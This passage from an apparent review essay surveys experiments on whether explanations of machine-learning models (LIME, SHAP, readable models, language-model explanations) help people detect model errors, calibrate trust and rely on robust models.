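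These changes are large, but the conditions favoured them. Snow is easy to see and name, both of the classifier's errors suggested that it was relying on snow, and almost half the students had already guessed this. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the question again. The students also judged only a bad classifier, so the results would look the same if LIME made people suspicious of every classifier.

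A second experiment avoided this last problem by asking people to choose between two classifiers. Both classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The original had learned to rely on incidental words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them labelled as atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the other classifier after removing many of these words by hand. They tested both on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

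| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the test score would choose the wrong classifier. Each version of the experiment had 100 crowdworkers, who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They compared explanations of both classifiers on six posts, and each explanation showed up to six words. Most chose the cleaned classifier in every version, and they did best when LIME explained posts that a program had picked to cover as many of the important words as possible.

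Every group saw explanations, so the experiment does not show how many people would have chosen correctly from the posts and predictions alone. But Ribeiro and colleagues cite a study by Groce and colleagues in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still missed its serious problems.

In a third experiment, crowdworkers repaired the original classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each produced a retrained classifier, five new people then worked on each of those, and a further round brought the number of classifiers to 250. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy rose on the web pages, which the workers did not know about. This is better evidence than a change in opinion because the experiment measured how well the repaired models performed. But the result may not carry over to tasks such as detecting pneumonia in X-rays,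 where few people could judge whether a faint pattern is relevant, since anyone can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

### Professionals looking for undisclosed faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company do a harder task, exploring a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Some had a readable model made of curves, like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, and the others had SHAP scores for a black-box model.

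The researchers planted six problems that are common in everyday work. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as someone might when carelessly filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at 38. The questions directed participants to the relevant features, and the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Even so, participants found only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Four noticed the jump at 38, and only one noticed that several job categories were duplicates.

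They were confident anyway, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart accurately showed what the model had learned, but the participant took it as a fact about income.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, as they should have been. But they rated it no less ready for deployment, and few people in either group expressed suspicion. About two thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment, mostly based on intuition and past experience.

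The readable model had some advantages. Its users read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP users did, and the rearranged charts made them more sceptical of the model. The two groups saw different models, but with almost equal test accuracy.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included a control group without interpretability tools, which neither of these studies had. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. They asked 119 practitioners questions about a dataset and a model, such as which small change to a person's record would reverse the prediction. Those with static charts from an interpretability tool spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools, which the researchers had expected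 to encourage more careful thought, did not help either.

The researchers attribute this to people stopping at the first answer that seems good enough, which they can get quickly from a chart. Experience with machine learning did not prevent this. The people who answered accurately tended to be more sceptical and less confident. The experiment does not show how well the tools would have worked if everyone had spent the same amount of time, so part of the harm may come from people using the charts instead of looking at the data more slowly.

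### Following a model that is sometimes wrong

Many users cannot reject or repair a model and can only decide, case by case, whether to follow it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments on this decision, in which 3,800 crowdworkers estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula, which in its simplest version included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

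People who saw a formula with two features were better at guessing the model's predictions than people who saw a black box with eight features, but they followed those predictions no more closely. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

To test error detection, the experiments used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because its formula adds the full amount for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not.

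| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of the formula on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates first | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

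Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The fourth experiment supports this, since a warning about the layout removed the effect.

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's price. If $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ the model's price and $u_2$ the final estimate, the weight of advice is

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}.$$

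The measure of how far people move their own estimate toward the model's price is 1 for someone who adopts that price and 0.5 for someone who settles halfway. It did not differ significantly between the readable two-feature model and the eight-feature black box, or between the black box and the same predictions labelled as a human expert's.

The formula did help the researchers, who saw from reading it that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments accordingly. A readable model can therefore help someone who inspects it in advance and still distract someone pricing one apartment after another. The participants were laypeople using one simple model, so doctors or engineers might behave differently.

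*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Anything that persuades people to accept such an AI's answers will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong.

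Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the people it was helping. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions. Some people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw highlighted words or, for the LSAT, a short written argument. Each condition had about 100 people.

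When people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, they judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, better than the AI or unaided people (82%). When they also saw highlighted words, they scored 88%. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

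Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of its errors on these reviews were easy for people to see, so participants may have learned to be wary of it.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for two answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they were no more accurate overall, perhaps because someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. In a sample of participants who described how they had worked, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

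### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now write explanations in fluent prose. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether these help people notice errors. They measured two parts of appropriate reliance separately. Agreement, $a$, is the share of the AI's correct answers that a person accepts. Recovery, $r$, is the share of its wrong answers that the person replaces with the right one. If the AI is right with frequency $p$, the person's accuracy is

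$$p\,a + (1-p)\,r.$$

Someone who accepts every answer has $a = 1$ and $r = 0$, and so is exactly as accurate as the AI. Cohen and colleagues fixed $p$ at 60% by choosing ten questions of which the AI had answered six correctly. The 20 university students in each condition solved either LSAT questions or picture puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern.

| Task | What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
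|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Picture puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

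On the picture puzzles, students with fluent explanations recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities. This is weak evidence that fluent explanations hide errors. The difference across the conditions just missed statistical significance (p = .055), accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of support, and the explanations and probabilities came from different models. Low recovery also does not necessarily mean that students trusted the AI too much. Students without any AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so many students who doubted a wrong answer from the AI probably could not find the right one.

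The LSAT results were the opposite. Students with the language model's explanations had the highest agreement and recovery, and they were the only group to do better than the AI alone. They were significantly more accurate than every other group. The result for recovery is less certain, because the paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, which suggests a copying error.

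Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. Probabilities may have been less useful on the LSAT because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The expert explanations, which Bansal and colleagues had also used, again did little to help. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

A language model's written argument can help a reader judge whether a particular answer is right, even if it does not faithfully describe what the model computed, because the reader can check the argument against the question. Such an argument is closer to the justification that Krishnan thinks people need than to a causal account of the model. It would not necessarily reveal that the model relies on a spurious feature.

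### Why reported trust can mislead

In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students first solved picture puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but not their confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but not their accuracy, which went to 48.8%.

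Much of the research on explanations measures only people's feeling of trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies of explainability and trust, two thirds of which relied mainly on surveys and questionnaires. The average correlation was about 0.2, so differences in explainability accounted for only about 4% of the variation in trust. This correlation is weak by the paper's own scale, although the abstract describes it as moderate. The results varied widely between studies.

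A stronger correlation would not have been better news. Trust is warranted only if it would change when the model's trustworthiness changed, so an experiment needs both a good model and a bad one, and people have to judge each with and without explanations. If $T$ is the average trust in each case, the benefit of the explanations is

$$\big(T_{\text{good}}^{\text{expl}} - T_{\text{bad}}^{\text{expl}}\big) - \big(T_{\text{good}}^{\text{none}} - T_{\text{bad}}^{\text{none}}\big).$$

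The benefit of explanations is how much more they raise trust in good models than in bad ones. If they raise trust in both by one point, the benefit is zero, although everyone reports more trust. The husky experiment cannot measure this benefit because it had no good classifier. In the 200-person study of models with planted signals, the benefit was one point for both heat maps and concept scores when people received no warning.

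People's reports can also differ from their behavior. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people were slightly more confident in the readable two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow it more closely. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, 70% of people found the AI helpful when it came with expert explanations, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but the explanations did not make them significantly more accurate.

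The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) distinguishes self-reported trust from observed trust, which researchers measure by how often people agree with a model. Observed trust is closer to reliance, but like self-reported trust, it can increase when an explanation is persuasive, whether or not the model is right. Researchers therefore have to count agreement with correct and incorrect answers separately.

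Trust may discourage people from checking. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who trusted the AI more used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) but used the underlying evidence less often (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations are small and do not prove that trust caused the difference, but they are a reason not to treat higher trust as a success in itself.

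### Average effects on accuracy

Accuracy is a more useful outcome because it depends on whether people follow the right answers. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options. In comparisons with 4,589 participants, people who had an AI with explanations performed better than people who worked alone, but the AI's answers might have produced the whole gain. In comparisons with 7,706 participants, explanations added only a small gain over the AI's answers alone.

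Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because studies with a greater risk of bias tended to report larger benefits. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it scored features, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the answer.

A small average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions. Language model explanations helped considerably with LSAT questions, while showing people the model's formula made them worse at correcting its price for an unusual apartment. The average also covers all kinds of ordinary errors, so it does not measure how well explanations help people detect when a model relies on spurious features.

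### Evidence about robustness

Researchers know much less about how people respond to evidence that a model is robust than about how they respond to explanations. One review of experiments on explanations, *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, included 229 full-text papers. There seem to be almost no experiments that tell people how accurate models are under attack and then measure whether they rely on the more robust one. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against people who work with AI, notes that most research on adversarial examples assumes a system with no person involved.

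The nearest evidence is about how people respond to performance they observe themselves. *Position* cites several studies in which people trusted an AI more as its predictions became more accurate, and argues that a few conspicuous errors quickly reduce trust. A strong attack would then lose some of its effect, because people would stop relying on the model. This kind of trust responds to the model's behavior, as warranted trust should, but only after errors have occurred and only if people notice them. A doctor who sees a confident diagnosis of an invisibly altered X-ray may have no reason to doubt it.

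A direct test could give people two models with the same ordinary accuracy but different accuracy under attack, show them both scores for each, and record which model they follow. It would need to include photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds as well as attacked ones, because people might take "robust" to mean reliable in any unfamiliar conditions. Adversarially trained image classifiers often lose more accuracy than ordinary ones when backgrounds change, so a correct robustness score could lead people to trust the wrong model.
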